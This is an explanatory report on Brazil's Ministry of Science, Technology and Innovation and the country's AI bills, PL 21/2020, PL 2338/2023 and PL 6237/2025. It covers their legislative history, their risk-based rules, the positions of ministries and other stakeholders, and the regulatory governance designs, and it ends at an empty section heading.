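# Brazil's science ministry and the AI bill PL 2338/2023

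## The ministry and the two bills, 2020 to 2026

Brazil has no general law on artificial intelligence. Congress has been working on one since February 2020, mainly through two bills ("PL" stands for *projeto de lei*, Portuguese for "bill"). PL 21/2020 was a short statement of principles, which the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed in September 2021. The Senate set it aside and in December 2024 passed a longer text, PL 2338/2023, whose duties grow with the risk a system poses. That bill then went to the Chamber, and the press had reported no vote there by early December 2026.

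The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) wrote Brazil's AI strategy in 2021 and coordinates the country's current AI investment plan. A deputy drafted the first AI bill, and a commission of jurists drafted the second. MCTI's role in either bill is harder to find than its role in strategy and funding.

### What the ministry does, and who runs it

Law 14.600 of 2023, which divides the federal government's work among ministries, makes MCTI responsible for national policy on science, technology and innovation, as well as digital transformation, automation, biosafety, space and nuclear policy. In practice the ministry funds and organises work in these areas. Its research council, CNPq, pays for scholarships and projects, and its financing agency, Finep, lends and grants money to companies and laboratories. Correio do Povo's *Em agenda no RS, ministra Luciana Santos confere chegada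 de maquinários* describes a typical ministerial engagement, a visit to check new equipment at Ceitec, the state semiconductor company.

MCTI has no general power to inspect or fine a company over its use of AI. It has some experience of regulation through CTNBio, the commission within the ministry that rules on the safety of genetically modified organisms, but it has no comparable body for software.

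Four other parts of the executive hold tools that an AI law would need:

- The Casa Civil, the president's coordinating office, settles disputes between ministries and clears the bills that the president sends to Congress.
- The Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services (MGI), which dates from 2023, runs digital government.
- The Justice Ministry handles consumer protection and digital rights.
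- The data protection authority, ANPD, has formal ties to the Justice Ministry but takes its own decisions, and can fine companies under the data protection law of 2018, the LGPD.

Three people have led MCTI since 2019. Marcos Pontes, an air force officer and Brazil's first astronaut, took office with President Jair Bolsonaro in January 2019 and left at the end of March 2022 to run for the Senate. Paulo Alvim, the ministry's secretary for innovation, replaced him for the rest of Bolsonaro's term. Luciana Santos, an engineer and the leader of the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB), has been minister since Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023.

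Santos may soon be replaced. Queiroz (2026), in *Nem esperou a Luciana cair*, an opinion column of 6 November, still treated her as the minister but named Gilberto Kassab, who leads the centrist PSD, and João Campos, a former mayor of Recife, as the favourites to succeed her. By 2 December the speculation had narrowed to Campos. According to JC's *Lula quer João Campos no comando de Ciência e Tecnologia* (2026), Lula wanted him to run the ministry in the new presidential term. Campos had not been appointed.

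It is also unclear how much of technology policy the next minister would control. JC expects MCTI to be strengthened, and links this to Lula's stated intention of building a Brazilian AI. Days earlier, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula avalia criar ministério com foco em governo digital* (2026) reported that Lula was considering a separate ministry to centralise technology policy and oversee the state computing companies Serpro and Dataprev. Both could happen, but the new ministry would be a strong rival to MCTI.

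### PL 21/2020: principles and light duties

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará, introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020. His text gave people affected by AI some rights to information and placed duties on those who develop and operate AI systems. Deputy Luísa Canziani, the bill's rapporteur in the full Chamber (the member who reports on a bill and rewrites it), replaced his text with a lighter version. The Chamber passed her version on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15.

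Most of that version consists of foundations, objectives and principles, among them beneficial purpose, human-centredness, non-discrimination, transparency, safety and responsible innovation. The operative part is a set of guidelines for the state:

- **Restraint.** Public bodies should make specific rules for AI only where compliance with existing law strictly requires them.
- **Sectoral regulation.** The competent body in each field acts within that field's own framework, so the central bank would deal with credit scoring and the health regulator with diagnostic software. The bill creates no AI authority.
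- **Risk.** Regulators should weigh the actual risks of a system, and compare them with the risks of doing the same job without AI. The bill has no list of banned or high-risk uses.
- **Liability.** Unless another law provides otherwise, rules on liability should rest on fault. An injured person would then have to show that a developer or operator had acted wrongly.

Even the transparency principle is narrow. It gives people the right to know that they are talking to a machine and who operates it. They can learn the general criteria behind a system only where it poses a relevant risk to fundamental rights, and trade secrets limit what they can see.

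The liability clause drew the sharpest criticism from lawyers, and specialists in civil liability wrote to the Senate against it. Brazilian law already imposes liability without fault for many risky activities, and under a fault rule the victim of an opaque system has to prove a mistake that only the company can see. Digital rights groups wanted a plain prohibition on discriminatory use, with someone to enforce it, instead of a provision for developers to mitigate the possibility of such use. They also complained that the Chamber had rushed the bill by using an urgency procedure that cut short the committee stage.

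Canziani defended the bill by arguing that detailed rules would quickly become outdated and would burden small Brazilian firms most, and that sectoral regulators already knew the risks in their own fields. The bill kept strict liability for consumer cases and for harm done by the state, which covers much of what ordinary people would sue over. It does not cover a job applicant rejected by a screening system, or anyone else without a consumer contract. The sectoral argument also works only where a regulator exists, and no agency specifically supervises hiring software.

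### The strategy and the ministry's silence on the bill

While the Chamber worked on PL 21/2020, MCTI under Pontes was producing the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), which it issued by ordinance on 6 April 2021. The two years of preparation included work by a consultant hired through UNESCO, a comparison with other countries' strategies, and a public consultation from December 2019 to March 2020 that drew about 1,000 contributions.

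One of the strategy's nine axes covers legislation, regulation and ethical use. The best evidence of what the ministry did with it is the Comitê de Governança da EBIA's *Relatório de Acompanhamento* (2022), the monitoring report from the committee that MCTI set up to carry out the strategy. Several of the axis's actions are consistent with PL 21/2020. The committee planned to map legal barriers to AI development and to promote regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. Elsewhere in the strategy, it wanted voluntary standards for managing risk. But the legislation axis also called for setting parameters for human intervention where an automated decision carries a high risk of harm, which Canziani's text barely addressed.

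To deal with Congress, the committee also planned to build and update a repository of laws, follow federal and state AI bills, and recommend an institutional position for the EBIA on each bill. The aim was to submit multi-sector positions in good time.

The committee had hardly any time left for PL 21/2020. It approved its thematic subcommittees on 1 July 2021, and the one on legislation met on 9 August and 10 September. The Chamber voted on the bill on 29 September. The next day, the full committee held its third meeting of the year and adopted its internal rules. PL 21/2020 appears once in the chapter on legislation, in a list of policies with which the axis was aligned, alongside the LGPD and a Senate bill on AI, PL 872/2021. The chapter contains no position for or against the bill and no proposed amendment. "Aligned" is weak evidence of support, because the same list includes technical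 standards and the national plan for connected devices.

A position from this subcommittee would not have been entirely the ministry's own either. ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, coordinated the subcommittee. The Comitê de Governança da EBIA lists 35 participants, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Facebook along with trade associations, universities and the transparency group Transparência Brasil. The three ministries that took part were MCTI, Foreign Affairs and Economy. The Casa Civil, the Justice Ministry and ANPD are not on the list. In the separate axis on public security, where the digital rights organisations LAPIN and Data Privacy Brasil led much of the work, the committee still listed "involve ANPD" as a future task.

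Within days of the EBIA's release, Ronaldo Lemos, a lawyer who had helped draft Brazil's internet law, called it "pathetic" in his newspaper column. He and others complained that it listed worthy intentions without budgets, deadlines, measurable targets or anyone clearly responsible for meeting them.

The committee's account partly answers these complaints. It presents the strategy as a starting point, with broad objectives that later work could turn into specific actions, and by the end of 2021 each axis had a coordinator and a short list of priorities. This answers the complaint about responsibility but does much less to answer the one about targets. In the public security axis, the indicator for many actions is just the percentage of the initiative completed. There is also no sign of a budget for the legislative repository. The report is dated December 2022, but it covers events only up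 to December 2021 and lists the repository as a priority for 2022. Under Santos, the ministry began revising the strategy in late 2023, and the 2024 investment plan, the PBIA, has since taken over most of its role.

### The jurists start again

In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of 18 jurists to prepare a substitute for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and two Senate bills on AI. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. The commission held public hearings that spring, took written contributions and studied foreign laws, above all the European Union's draft AI Act.

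The jurists delivered a report of more than 900 pages on 6 December 2022. MCTI's monitoring report is dated the same month. The jurists kept little of PL 21/2020 beyond some of its principles. Their draft gave enforceable rights to people affected by AI systems, classified systems by risk, made operators of high-risk systems liable regardless of fault, and called for a supervisory authority with power to impose penalties. Pacheco filed the draft as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023.

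The move from PL 21/2020 to the jurists' draft also changed who had to be persuaded. PL 21/2020 would have let a ministry leave AI to the existing regulators and carry on funding research. The jurists' draft required a body in the executive to become or supervise an AI regulator, and MCTI was not an obvious candidate.

In August 2023 the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI, known as CTIA, to work on the bill. Carlos Viana chaired it and Eduardo Gomes was rapporteur. The vice-chair was Marcos Pontes, who had won a Senate seat for São Paulo in October 2022 as a member of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party. Gomes published a first full rewrite in April 2024 and revised it several times that year as industry, artists' groups and the opposition pressed for changes. One late concession to the opposition removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list.

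In November 2023 Pontes filed a substitute for the entire bill, and during 2024 he argued for lighter duties on developers and more time before a vote. He worried that heavy compliance costs would hold back Brazilian companies and researchers, who were already at a disadvantage.

Pontes's proposals clearly resemble the EBIA, the strategy he had signed as minister, which included plans to map legal barriers and use sandboxes. But the EBIA was a programme of government work and didn't have to set out companies' duties, as a senator's substitute bill must. His amendments are also not evidence of MCTI's view at the time, because Santos then led the ministry in a government that Pontes opposed.

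### The bill in the Chamber

The dates from the Senate's vote to the end of 2025 are these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2024 | CTIA approves Gomes's final text |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate passes PL 2338/2023 and drops PL 21/2020 |
| March 2025 | The bill reaches the Chamber |
| May 2025 | A special committee starts work, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur |
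| Mid to late 2025 | The committee holds public hearings |
| December 2025 | The executive sends Congress its own bill on the governing bodies, PL 6237/2025 |

Canziani, the deputy who had cut PL 21/2020 down to principles, now chaired the committee examining the bill that had displaced it, but the drafting fell to Ribeiro, of the centre-right Progressistas party.

The Chamber came close to voting on the bill in June 2026, but its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted an understanding with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Under the constitution, if the Chamber amends a bill that began in the Senate, the amendments go back to the senators, who can reject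 them and send their own version to the president of the Republic. Without a deal, the Chamber's changes might therefore never become law.

No deal was reached before the campaign for the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the elections. Companies had no general AI law, but they faced strict and immediate rules on AI from the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described him as keeping the subject on his agenda during the campaign.

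The bill had made little progress by the time of the election. On 1 October it was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Senators also had narrower AI bills of their own, including PL 846/2026 on the public sector's use of AI. In early November, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described the bill's requirement that AI developers pay rights holders as a proposal.

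On 3 December, Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). This was the year's last opening for the AI bill, but a bill that still needed an agreement between the two houses would compete with the budget for voting time.

If PL 2338/2023 is still unfinished when the legislature ends on 31 January 2027, it will not be shelved as many other bills will be, because the Chamber's rules exempt bills that came from the Senate. The special committee, however, expires with the legislature. The newly elected deputies would then have to form another committee or take the bill straight to the floor. There might also be a new rapporteur and a new science minister.

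## Positions on risk-based rules

PL 2338/2023 regulates AI according to what people use it for. The bill would impose few duties for a language model that suggests recipes, but many more if a hospital used the same model to help diagnose patients. MCTI has said almost nothing in public about this approach. The Justice Ministry, MGI and the president's communications office have said more, and they want different things from it.

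### How the Senate's text sorts AI systems

The text places duties on developers, who build a system, on deployers, who put it to use, and more loosely on distributors. Under article 12, they may assess a system's level of risk before it goes on the market. Earlier drafts made this preliminary assessment compulsory. Gomes, in a *Complementação de voto* (a rapporteur's supplementary opinion) of 28 November 2024, turned it into a recommended practice. With or without an assessment, the following rules apply:

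| Category | Articles | Main examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | 13 | Harmful manipulation; child sexual abuse material; predicting crime from a person's traits or past; social scoring by the state; autonomous weapons; live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for policing | Ban |
| High risk | 14 to 16 | Hiring; student selection; access to essential services; courts; medical diagnosis; self-driving vehicles | Governance measures (art. 18), an impact assessment (art. 25) and stronger rights for the people affected (art. 6) |
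| General-purpose and generative AI | 29 to 33 | Large models with many possible uses | Risk assessment, documentation and a summary of training data |
| All systems | 5 | Any AI that affects people | Rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination |

Article 14 of the bill lists high-risk uses, and article 15 sets criteria for adding others, such as the potential for harm, the effect on vulnerable people and whether the damage is reversible. Article 16 leaves the details to the SIA, the national system of AI regulators that the bill would create. Under article 50, regulators could fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation.

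Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants, and the software rejects a woman before any recruiter has read her CV. The bill would apply as follows:

1. The software company may carry out a preliminary assessment, but it can skip this step.
2. Article 13 does not ban the ranking of applicants, so the product is legal.
3. Article 14, item III, covers recruitment and screening, so the product is high-risk.
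4. Under article 18, the software company and the retailer must document the system, test it and act against discriminatory bias, each according to its role.
5. Article 25 requires an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of the system's risks to people's rights and of the measures that would reduce them.
6. The applicant has a right to know that she is dealing with AI. Under article 6 she can also ask for an explanation, contest the result and request a human review, within the limits of what is technically feasible.

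Under PL 21/2020, a rejected applicant could at most have learned the general criteria behind the ranking. PL 2338/2023 gives her much more, but its weakness is that the first step, in which the software company classifies its product's risk, is optional. If the company skips it, the applicant may be the first person to ask whether the product is high-risk.

### What MCTI said

No formal MCTI opinion on PL 2338/2023 has been found. One may exist, because ministries can send their views on a bill to the Casa Civil without publishing them. MCTI appears rarely, if at all, in the congressional hearings that dealt with the risk rules.

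On 26 October 2023, the Senate's temporary committee, CTIA, held a hearing on the central questions of AI regulation, including risk. The verbatim record, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), names an adviser from the Justice Ministry among the speakers but nobody from MCTI. On 1 July 2024, CTIA held a hearing on risk categories at the request of Marcos Pontes. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião* (2024) lists eight guests, mostly from business groups and none from a ministry. These are only two hearings, and CTIA heard 83 speakers in 2023 alone.

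Senators called Minister Luciana Santos to a hearing on the national AI plan and on Conecta e Capacita, a connectivity and training programme, according to the Senado Federal transcript. In October 2025 Luis Fernandes, then acting minister, attended a Senado Federal hearing on the effects of public policy on AI. Neither hearing had the bill's risk rules as its stated subject.

The ministry's best opportunity to speak in the Chamber came on 26 August 2025, when the special committee discussed infrastructure, funding and regulatory sandboxes. *Informativo Semanal* (Abinee, 2025), a bulletin from the electronics industry association, listed eight guests, including Henrique de Oliveira Miguel, who directed MCTI's department of digital science, technology and innovation. It is unclear whether he spoke. *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*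 (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) reports that 16.7% of the speakers that day came from the government, 33.3% from the private sector and 50% from academia. Those figures are consistent with six speakers, only one of them from the government, and that speaker may have been another guest, an official from the state development bank BNDES.

Another guest, Fábio Borges de Oliveira, directed the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, a research unit of MCTI. In his slides (Oliveira (2025), in *Comissão Especial*), he suggested alternatives to "AI agent", the bill's term for developers, deployers and distributors. The industry usually uses that term for software that acts on its own. The suggestion is sensible, but it came from a laboratory director and concerned terminology rather than risk-based rules.

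Everton Goursand de Freitas, an MCTI official who coordinated digital transformation projects, spoke on the opening panel of the special committee's seminar on the bill, held in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025. *Informação Técnica*, the Chamber consultants' summary (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), records that he described the AI plan, public data infrastructure and the training of specialists as steps towards technological sovereignty. It records no view from him on high-risk systems, bans or duties.

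### The Justice Ministry's case for rights

Within the executive, the Justice Ministry supported the bill's approach most clearly. Estela Aranha, the ministry's special adviser on digital rights, had been one of the 18 jurists who wrote the draft. At the October 2023 hearing, she defended its combination of risk-based rules and rights for people affected by AI.

Her main argument was that the bill had to create individual rights itself because Brazil did not have the same set of laws as the EU. The EU could leave these rights out of its AI Act, she said, because its data protection law already contained many of them, including human review. Her comparison is largely accurate. Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of an automated decision but does not guarantee that a human will do it.

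Marcela Mattiuzzo, who spoke for Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, accepted risk-based regulation but criticized the draft for giving people the same rights whatever the system's risk, with no guidance on how to adapt them. Aranha answered that the rights were general but the effort they demanded should vary with the impact. For example, a worker whose pay depends on an algorithm must be able to find out how much a job will pay.

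The Senate later moved towards Mattiuzzo's position. It kept a few basic rights for everyone, but granted the rights to explanation, contestation and human review only for high-risk systems.

### The bargaining of late 2024

Gomes's opinion of 28 November 2024 loosened the risk rules in several other ways. He described the result as relying more on checks after a system is in use and much less on checks beforehand, and he contrasted it with Europe's precautionary approach. The main changes were these:

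- Large-scale use no longer counted towards a high-risk classification, because developers train most AI systems on large amounts of data.
- Educational software became high-risk only where it is the determining factor in selecting students or assessing their progress.
- Research, testing and development before release fell outside the law, except for tests in real conditions.
- The public would take part in impact assessments only after the event.
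- Sectoral authorities, the existing regulators of fields such as health or banking, gained more say over impact assessments.

The committee planned to vote on 3 December, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça*, but it voted two days later. Before the vote, Gomes removed internet applications, including social networks' recommendation algorithms, from the high-risk list in a further *Complementação de voto*. He accepted the opposition's complaint that the item was too vague and could affect freedom of expression. He rejected amendments that would have kept or reworded the item, including one by Humberto Costa, a senator from Lula's Workers' Party (PT).

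The other dispute concerned "information integrity", the idea that people should have access to reliable, accurate and consistent information. Opposition senators feared that regulators would use it to control speech. Marcos Rogério, of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, wanted to stop regulators from considering risks to information integrity, free expression and democracy when they identified new high-risk uses. Gomes refused, pointing out that the UN, UNESCO and the G20 had already adopted the concept. In November, though, he had reworded its definition to rule out censorship. Information integrity remained one of the law's foundations in the text the Senate passed.

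There is much less evidence of what the government itself conceded. In late November, an article in Brasil de Fato, a left-wing outlet, argued that the government had first pushed for stronger protections and then softened its position. It linked the change to the economic ministries and the Ministry of Industry and Commerce joining the talks, and suggested that business lobbying might explain it. The timing fits Gomes's changes, but he attributed them to senators' amendments, so no particular concession can be traced to a particular ministry.

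The result shows what the government was willing to accept. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the committee approved the bill in a symbolic vote, with no individual count, after a deal between the party groups. The governing camp had lost the item on social networks but kept the one on information integrity. PT senators also failed to secure guaranteed human review when an automated system punishes or dismisses a worker. Gomes left that debate to future executive policy.

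### What the executive asked of the Chamber

Secom, the president's communications office, treated the Senate's compromise as a base to build on. Its secretary for digital policy, João Brant, told the special committee on 10 September 2025 that the bill should not deal with disinformation, a choice he credited to the Senate. But he considered its provisions on deepfakes inadequate. Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025) record his proposals, which drew on a working group of 20 specialists:

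- a ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent, and a stronger ban on those showing children;
- labels on synthetic content that also identify the person shown and whether that person agreed;
- some responsibility for AI providers whose systems produce criminal deepfakes of public figures or brands;
- protection for satire, parody and criticism.

Brant argued that a social network may not know that a video is fake, but a generative system receives the request to make it. He accepted that liability needed careful treatment and called the proposals preliminary.

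MGI spoke six days later as a large user of AI. Renan Gaya, a director in its digital government secretariat, told the committee that 42 federal bodies were running 117 AI tools and that only eight had issued guidelines. The *Informação Técnica* on that hearing sets out his proposed amendments (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025).

Gaya was among those who wanted to tighten the bill. He wanted the preliminary assessment in article 12 to be compulsory again, but simplified, with an official method ready within two years. He also wanted companies to take on certain duties that the text placed only on public bodies, such as shutting down a high-risk system whose risks cannot be reduced.

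His other amendments would reduce the state's obligations. AI used in decisions about benefits and essential services would be high-risk only if it operated with a high degree of autonomy and determined the outcome. Small municipalities would get the flexibility that the bill already gave to start-ups. Citizens would have a right to human review only of fully automated decisions, and would get an explanation when an official made the final decision with help from AI.

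Other federal bodies discussed risk-based rules more briefly. The Finance Ministry's slides for the hearing of 19 August, *Oportunidades de fomento à Infraestrutura de IA no Brasil* (2025), promoted Brazil as a base for sustainable data centres. Alexandre Amorim, who ran the state computing company Serpro, asked deputies to consider the cost of making high-risk systems explainable. Serpro had built more than 250 AI tools, so it would bear some of that cost. In December 2025, the executive's bill, PL 6237/2025, proposed classifying more uses as high-risk.

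### Lists, costs and rights

Companies object to fixed rules mainly because they become outdated. ABES (2023), the software association that had coordinated the EBIA's subcommittee on legislation, warned senators against a law that would be obsolete before the president signed it. It argued that Brazil was in a race for innovation, not regulation. The Federal Court of Accounts, which audits the government, had also warned of excessive or premature rules, according to Gomes's June 2024 report.

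But leaving the details for later also creates uncertainty. Jonathan Goudinho of IBM told the Chamber that terms such as "potential for harm" and "reversibility" were too open to interpretation, and asked for scales of severity or probability like those that companies use in risk management. As a compromise, Gomes proposed an open list that regulators could add to if they justified each addition. He argued that a closed list would favour companies whose uses were just as risky but not on it. MGI also accepted leaving details to later regulation, including the definition of "essential services". Secom wanted more of the bans in the law itself.

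IBM's strongest argument was about who should carry out the impact assessment. Article 25 places the duty on both developers and deployers, but only the deployer knows how the system will be used, and so controls much of the risk. For example, a company may sell access to a language model that one customer uses in a shop and another uses for medical diagnosis. Goudinho proposed that developers supply the information and deployers make the assessment. This would work well for the hiring software if the retailer could get enough information to test for bias. Goudinho also objected that articles 29 to 33 covered free and open models without enough regard to their purpose or the developer's size.

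The think tank ITS Rio applied the argument about cost to the government's own projects. Its *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, which compares the AI plan with the bill, found that 33 of the 37 actions in an annex to the plan were for the public sector. It also found that the bill could place up to 14 additional "brakes" on them, with the heaviest load on health and education. This supports MGI's concern about public services, but counting obligations does not measure what each one costs, since a short document and a full impact assessment could each count as one brake.

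André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, disagreed that the duties were excessive. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, he told the Fortaleza seminar that the bill was more flexible than the European model and that developers could meet most of its demands by documenting their work. The 2024 concessions support his comparison with Europe, at least on preliminary checks. They also included simpler rules for innovation and public-interest projects, although Goudinho found these too vague to rely on.

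Civil society advocates want binding duties because AI harms some groups more than others. Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris, an internet research institute, told senators in 2023 that principles alone could not deal with harms that fall especially on Black Brazilians. She wanted a ban on predictive policing and on facial recognition for public security, and impact assessments that were more than a checklist. She also thought clear duties would give companies legal certainty. The Senate's text only partly meets her requests, because article 13 still allows police to use live facial recognition in some cases. Júlio Araújo, a linguist at the Federal University of Ceará, later asked for impact assessments to break down their data by race, gender and territory. Without this breakdown, a hiring system could look accurate on average while failing one group badly.

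Aranha's position was close to Rodrigues's, and MGI's was more mixed. MGI's compulsory preliminary assessment would make it harder for a risky system to go unnoticed, but its limit on human review would weaken protection at a later stage, because people may trust an AI system's output too much and fail to question it. Gomes gave this reason for rejecting an exemption for court systems under human supervision. An official who approves almost every recommendation is still formally making the decisions. Under MGI's wording, a citizen who lost a benefit that way would be entitled to an explanation, but not to have another person review the case.

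## Who should coordinate AI regulation

Nearly every Brazilian regulator oversees companies that use AI. The Senate's text of PL 2338/2023 and the executive's bill of December 2025, PL 6237/2025, would both link these regulators in a national system, the SIA. The Senate chose ANPD, the data protection agency, to lead it, while the executive's bill would keep ANPD as a regulator but put a council of ministers above it.

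### The Senate's version

Article 45 of PL 2338/2023 makes ANPD the coordinator of the SIA. Under article 46, ANPD issues general rules for all AI, while the sectoral authorities write specific rules for their own fields. Article 47 also gives ANPD full powers over economic activities that no sectoral authority covers. For software that reads X-rays, ANPD could set the general format of an impact assessment, and the health regulator, Anvisa, would add the requirements specific to diagnosis. For software that ranks job applicants, ANPD would probably do both.

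Palma (2025) defended this division of labour in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, a legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil. Companies and public bodies use AI to monitor dams, analyse clinical tests and control road traffic, and she thought no single "super agency" could have the expertise or the budget to regulate all these uses. She also saw a considerable risk that such an agency would be open to capture.

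ANPD's general rules would bind the whole system, but Palma argued that the coordinator should have no hierarchical power over the other regulators. If ANPD and the central bank interpreted a general rule differently, neither would have authority over the other. Palma therefore proposed a shared agenda of planned rules, coordinated decisions, and a way to resolve conflicts, along with changes to the law on regulatory agencies.

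### ANPD's case for the job

ANPD published a preliminary analysis of the bill in July 2023 and a technical note that October. In April 2024, Gomes, the Senate rapporteur, released his first rewrite, which included the SIA but let the executive choose the coordinator. ANPD published a set of proposed amendments, *PL 2338* (2024), in May.

ANPD supported Gomes's hybrid model, in which bodies such as the central bank and the telecommunications regulator, Anatel, would keep their powers under a common coordinator. It considered itself the best candidate because data protection already covers the public and private sectors and it had technical and regulatory experience. This argument is convincing for AI systems that process personal data, such as those used in hiring or credit, but less so for a system that monitors a dam. Still, few federal bodies have such a broad remit, and a new agency would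 take years to build. The Senate's final text named ANPD as coordinator.

ANPD also wanted the coordinator to be protected from political control. It proposed defining the coordinator as a body with no hierarchical subordination, administrative and financial autonomy, and fixed terms for directors, in wording that closely follows Brazil's 2019 law on regulatory agencies. One reason it gave was that the coordinator would have to regulate the government itself. Palma's summary of the bill's later definition mentions only technical and decision-making autonomy, but ANPD gained most of these guarantees anyway when it became a regulatory agency in 2025.

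Several of its other amendments concerned the substance of the law:

- One definition of "general-purpose AI system" would replace three overlapping ones, so that the law would not tie itself to current technology. The Senate still passed separate references to generative AI.
- People would have a right to human intervention or review, while human oversight would become a governance duty. Those overseeing a high-risk system would need to understand its limits, know about the tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override or stop it.
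- Public bodies would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using biometric systems.
- The definition of a regulatory sandbox would follow the existing law on start-ups, with a time limit and conditions set in advance.

### Why the executive sent its own bill

Under article 61 of the constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal bodies, and the Supreme Court has applied the same rule to laws that change what those bodies do. A senator proposed PL 2338/2023, which would give the data protection regulator, ANPD, a new job and set up advisory bodies within the executive. A company facing a fine could therefore challenge its regulator's authority. Under the court's case law, the president's signature would not fix the problem. If the court struck down the articles on the bill's AI governance system (SIA), AI companies would still have duties, but nobody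 would clearly be responsible for enforcing them.

Something similar happened in 2018, when Congress first tried to create ANPD in the data protection law. President Michel Temer vetoed the articles creating the authority because they had not come from the executive. He then created it himself through a provisional measure, which takes effect at once but needs Congress's later approval.

Lula sent PL 6237/2025 to Congress on 8 December 2025. In a technical note approved in January 2026, CGI.br (2026), the committee of government, business, academic and civil society members that guides Brazilian internet policy, explained the bill as a way to avoid the constitutional problem with the Senate's text. The ministers who signed the bill's explanatory memorandum did not mention this problem, but wrote that the executive should propose how to organise itself.

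The executive needed its own bill because of the constitutional problem, but Lula could have used that bill to propose the Senate's SIA unchanged. Marques Junior (2025), a director of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB), pointed out within days that the bill altered the Senate's arrangement, and asked for the institute's AI committee to review it.

### The two designs compared

| Body | PL 2338/2023, as the Senate passed it | PL 6237/2025 |
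|---|---|---|
| CBIA | Does not exist | Highest body for AI policy, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of ANPD |
| ANPD | Coordinator, author of general rules and residual regulator | Author of binding general rules and residual regulator, with a seat on the CBIA |
| Sectoral authorities | Specific rules and enforcement in their own fields | The same, taking account of guidance from the CBIA and ANPD |
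| CRIA | Permanent council for regulatory cooperation | Advisory committee of civil society and business, including people affected by AI |
| CECIA | Advisory committee of experts and scientists | The same, with members independent of the regulated sectors |
| Bodies that carry out AI policy | Not a separate part of the SIA | Part of the SIA, on terms that a later regulation would set |

The CBIA would set national AI policy and advise the president on new legislation. It would also approve strategic guidelines for ANPD and the sectoral authorities to implement. It would have to consult the relevant SIA members before adopting guidelines, but their views would not bind it. Its listed powers do not include fining companies or overturning regulators' decisions.

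ANPD would issue binding rules on what companies disclose, how they assess impacts and how they report serious incidents. It could also sign agreements with other regulators on who does what. Sectoral authorities could require a qualified technical expert to take responsibility for a high-risk system before it goes on the market. During an investigation, the competition authority, Cade, could order the developers of high-risk systems to open their training data.

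The executive also wanted the SIA to promote AI. The Senate's version calls it a national system of "regulation and governance", and PL 6237/2025 adds "development" to the name. Article 3 would allow federal bodies to support research, local production of components, cloud computing and models suited to Brazil's language and culture. Article 13 covers training, digital literacy and help for workers harmed by AI. Neither article provides a budget, and much of article 3 only permits what ministries already do.

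PL 6237/2025 would achieve little by itself. It refers to obligations "in this law" but contains no list of high-risk uses, no scale of fines, and almost no direct duties on companies. Most of these provisions are in PL 2338/2023, so the executive's bill depends on the Senate's for most of the rules its regulators would enforce.

### How a new use would become high-risk

Suppose a bank uses AI to predict which customers are short of money, so that it can offer them expensive loans, and that the law does not yet list this use as high-risk. Under PL 6237/2025, the process would go like this:

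1. The central bank starts the process on its own initiative, or the CBIA demands one under article 2. A consumer group can ask for one, but only the sectoral authorities, ANPD and the CBIA can make a formal proposal.
2. The central bank assesses how likely and how serious the harm is. Article 7 lists seven criteria, including the effect on vulnerable groups and whether the damage can be repaired.
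3. It analyses the regulatory impact, hears from banks and customers, and consults the rest of the SIA. ANPD sets the standard procedure, but its opinion on this case is not binding.
4. The central bank decides. If it declares the use high-risk, it must state the legal consequences and give banks a transition period.
5. Under article 8, the central bank writes the detailed rules, supervises the banks and can order audits. ANPD adds the use to a public list of high-risk uses.

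Regulators might well want to examine an app that offers adults an AI companion, because the bill's criteria include harm to mental and social health. If no sectoral authority covers the app, ANPD would take the central bank's place, setting the procedure, applying it and enforcing the result. The CBIA could demand that ANPD open a process, but not that it reach a particular conclusion.

The boundary between the two cases may depend on a political decision. Under article 1, the executive would choose which sectoral authorities join the SIA. If it included the Labour Ministry, for example, that ministry might take over regulating hiring software from ANPD.

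Article 8 also lets regulators examine a single product. After a reasoned request, and with a chance for the company to defend itself, they could order the company to reclassify the product or carry out an impact assessment. A regulator could therefore still act if a developer had skipped the optional preliminary assessment in PL 2338/2023. A later regulation would have to set out how these requests work.

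### No guaranteed seat for MCTI

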